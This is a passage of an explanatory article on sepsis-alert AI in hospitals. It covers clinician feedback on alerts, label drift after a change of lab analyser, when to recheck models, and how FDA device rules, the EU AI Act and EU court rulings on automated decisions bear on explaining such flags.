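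Once the display is live, clinicians need a quick way to disagree with it. TREWS lets them confirm an alert, dismiss it or pause it until they know more, and one hospital added a button for questions about the system's behaviour. A threshold display should record separately whether the clinician disputes the flag, a label or the underlying measurement. Developers would deal with disputed flags, the panel with disputed labels, and the laboratory or ward staff with disputed measurements.

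The hospital should not treat these responses as the correct answers. TREWS users dismissed many true cases, and of the 10,644 patients in whom they confirmed sepsis, only 5,388 met the researchers' definition in a later review of the records. Some of the others may have had sepsis that the definition missed. A model retrained on only the users' judgements or only the researchers' could learn the errors in them.

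### When to check again

A change to one part of the system can make earlier checks out of date.

| What changes | What to recheck in the model | What to recheck in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| The model | accuracy, contributions and operating threshold | agreement with the new contributions |
| The laboratory test | accuracy with the new readings | the cut-off and its neutral zone |
| The clinical guideline | accuracy, if treatment changes | the cut-off, its source and its wording |

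The COMPOSER team tracks the median of every input and regularly checks the model's sensitivity and the share of its alerts that are correct. The team decided in advance how far performance could fall before it would retrain the model.

This monitoring could miss a problem with the labels. Suppose a new analyser reads lactate 0.2 mmol/L higher. In the original sepsis model, this adds only 0.12 to each patient's log-odds, but patients whose lactate would have read 1.9 or 2.0 now get the label "supports". COMPOSER's patients with sepsis had a median lactate of 2.4, and the middle half ranged from 1.6 to 4.3, so a shift of 0.2 in the median might not be noticed. The hospital should therefore also track how often each label appears.

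### United States law

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software.

In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made clear that software giving a risk score or the probability of a condition should be regulated as a device, according to MedTech Dive. Under that guidance, the score of 0.375 is enough to make the invented program a device, however well the hospital explains it. The FDA relaxed parts of the guidance in January 2026, so a hospital should check its software against the current version.

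Threshold labels alone would do little to meet the independent-review condition, because they show why a value was labelled rather than why the model flagged the patient. Showing how much each covariate contributed to the score comes closer to meeting it, especially alongside information about the model's inputs, development and validation. It is less clear how much a doctor must understand about a complex model to review the basis for its flag. A program that only compared values with published cut-offs, without giving a score, would have a better case for exemption, although the urgency of a sepsis alert would count against it.

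The FDA has authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore as a class II device, the middle of its three risk classes (FDA, 2024). Under the agency's description of this type of device, which Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* page reproduces, the device must not be the sole basis for assessing whether a patient has sepsis. A hospital that adds its own labels to an authorised device still has to check them.

### European Union law

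The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, so most sepsis classifiers would probably be high-risk. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret and use its output properly. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override it.

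A list of covariates with thresholds would not satisfy Article 13 by itself, because the hospital also needs information such as accuracy and known risks. The list could support human oversight by helping a doctor question a flag. But if it appeared to explain how the model works when it did not, it could encourage the over-reliance that Article 14 is meant to prevent.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain individual decisions and of the AI system's role in them. It applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes systems for emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. Article 86 may therefore not cover a sepsis flag on a ward, but it might cover the same program if an emergency department used it to decide which patients to see first. Where the article applies, threshold labels could describe the medical reasons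 for a decision but not the AI's role in it.

The Act as passed in 2024 set start dates of 2 August 2026 for high-risk uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Hospitals need to check the latest consolidated text for the current dates and any change in how the Act covers medical devices.

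EU data protection law already applies. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The company might meet this requirement by saying how far different data would have changed the result, but not by simply providing a complex formula.

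By that standard, "respiratory rate 24, supports" is inadequate for the original sepsis model, which does not use the clinicians' cut-off. A better explanation would be that the model would not have flagged the patient if their respiratory rate had been 21 and everything else had been the same. Threshold labels would come closer to meeting the standard for the recoded model, which uses the cut-offs, but the patient would still need to know how the model combined them.

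It is not settled whether the ruling covers sepsis flags. It concerns decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A doctor who examines the patient and reaches her own conclusion is not relying solely on the program. But in an earlier case, C-634/21, the same court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on the score. A patient would therefore have a stronger claim to an explanation in a hospital where staff almost always follow the flag.
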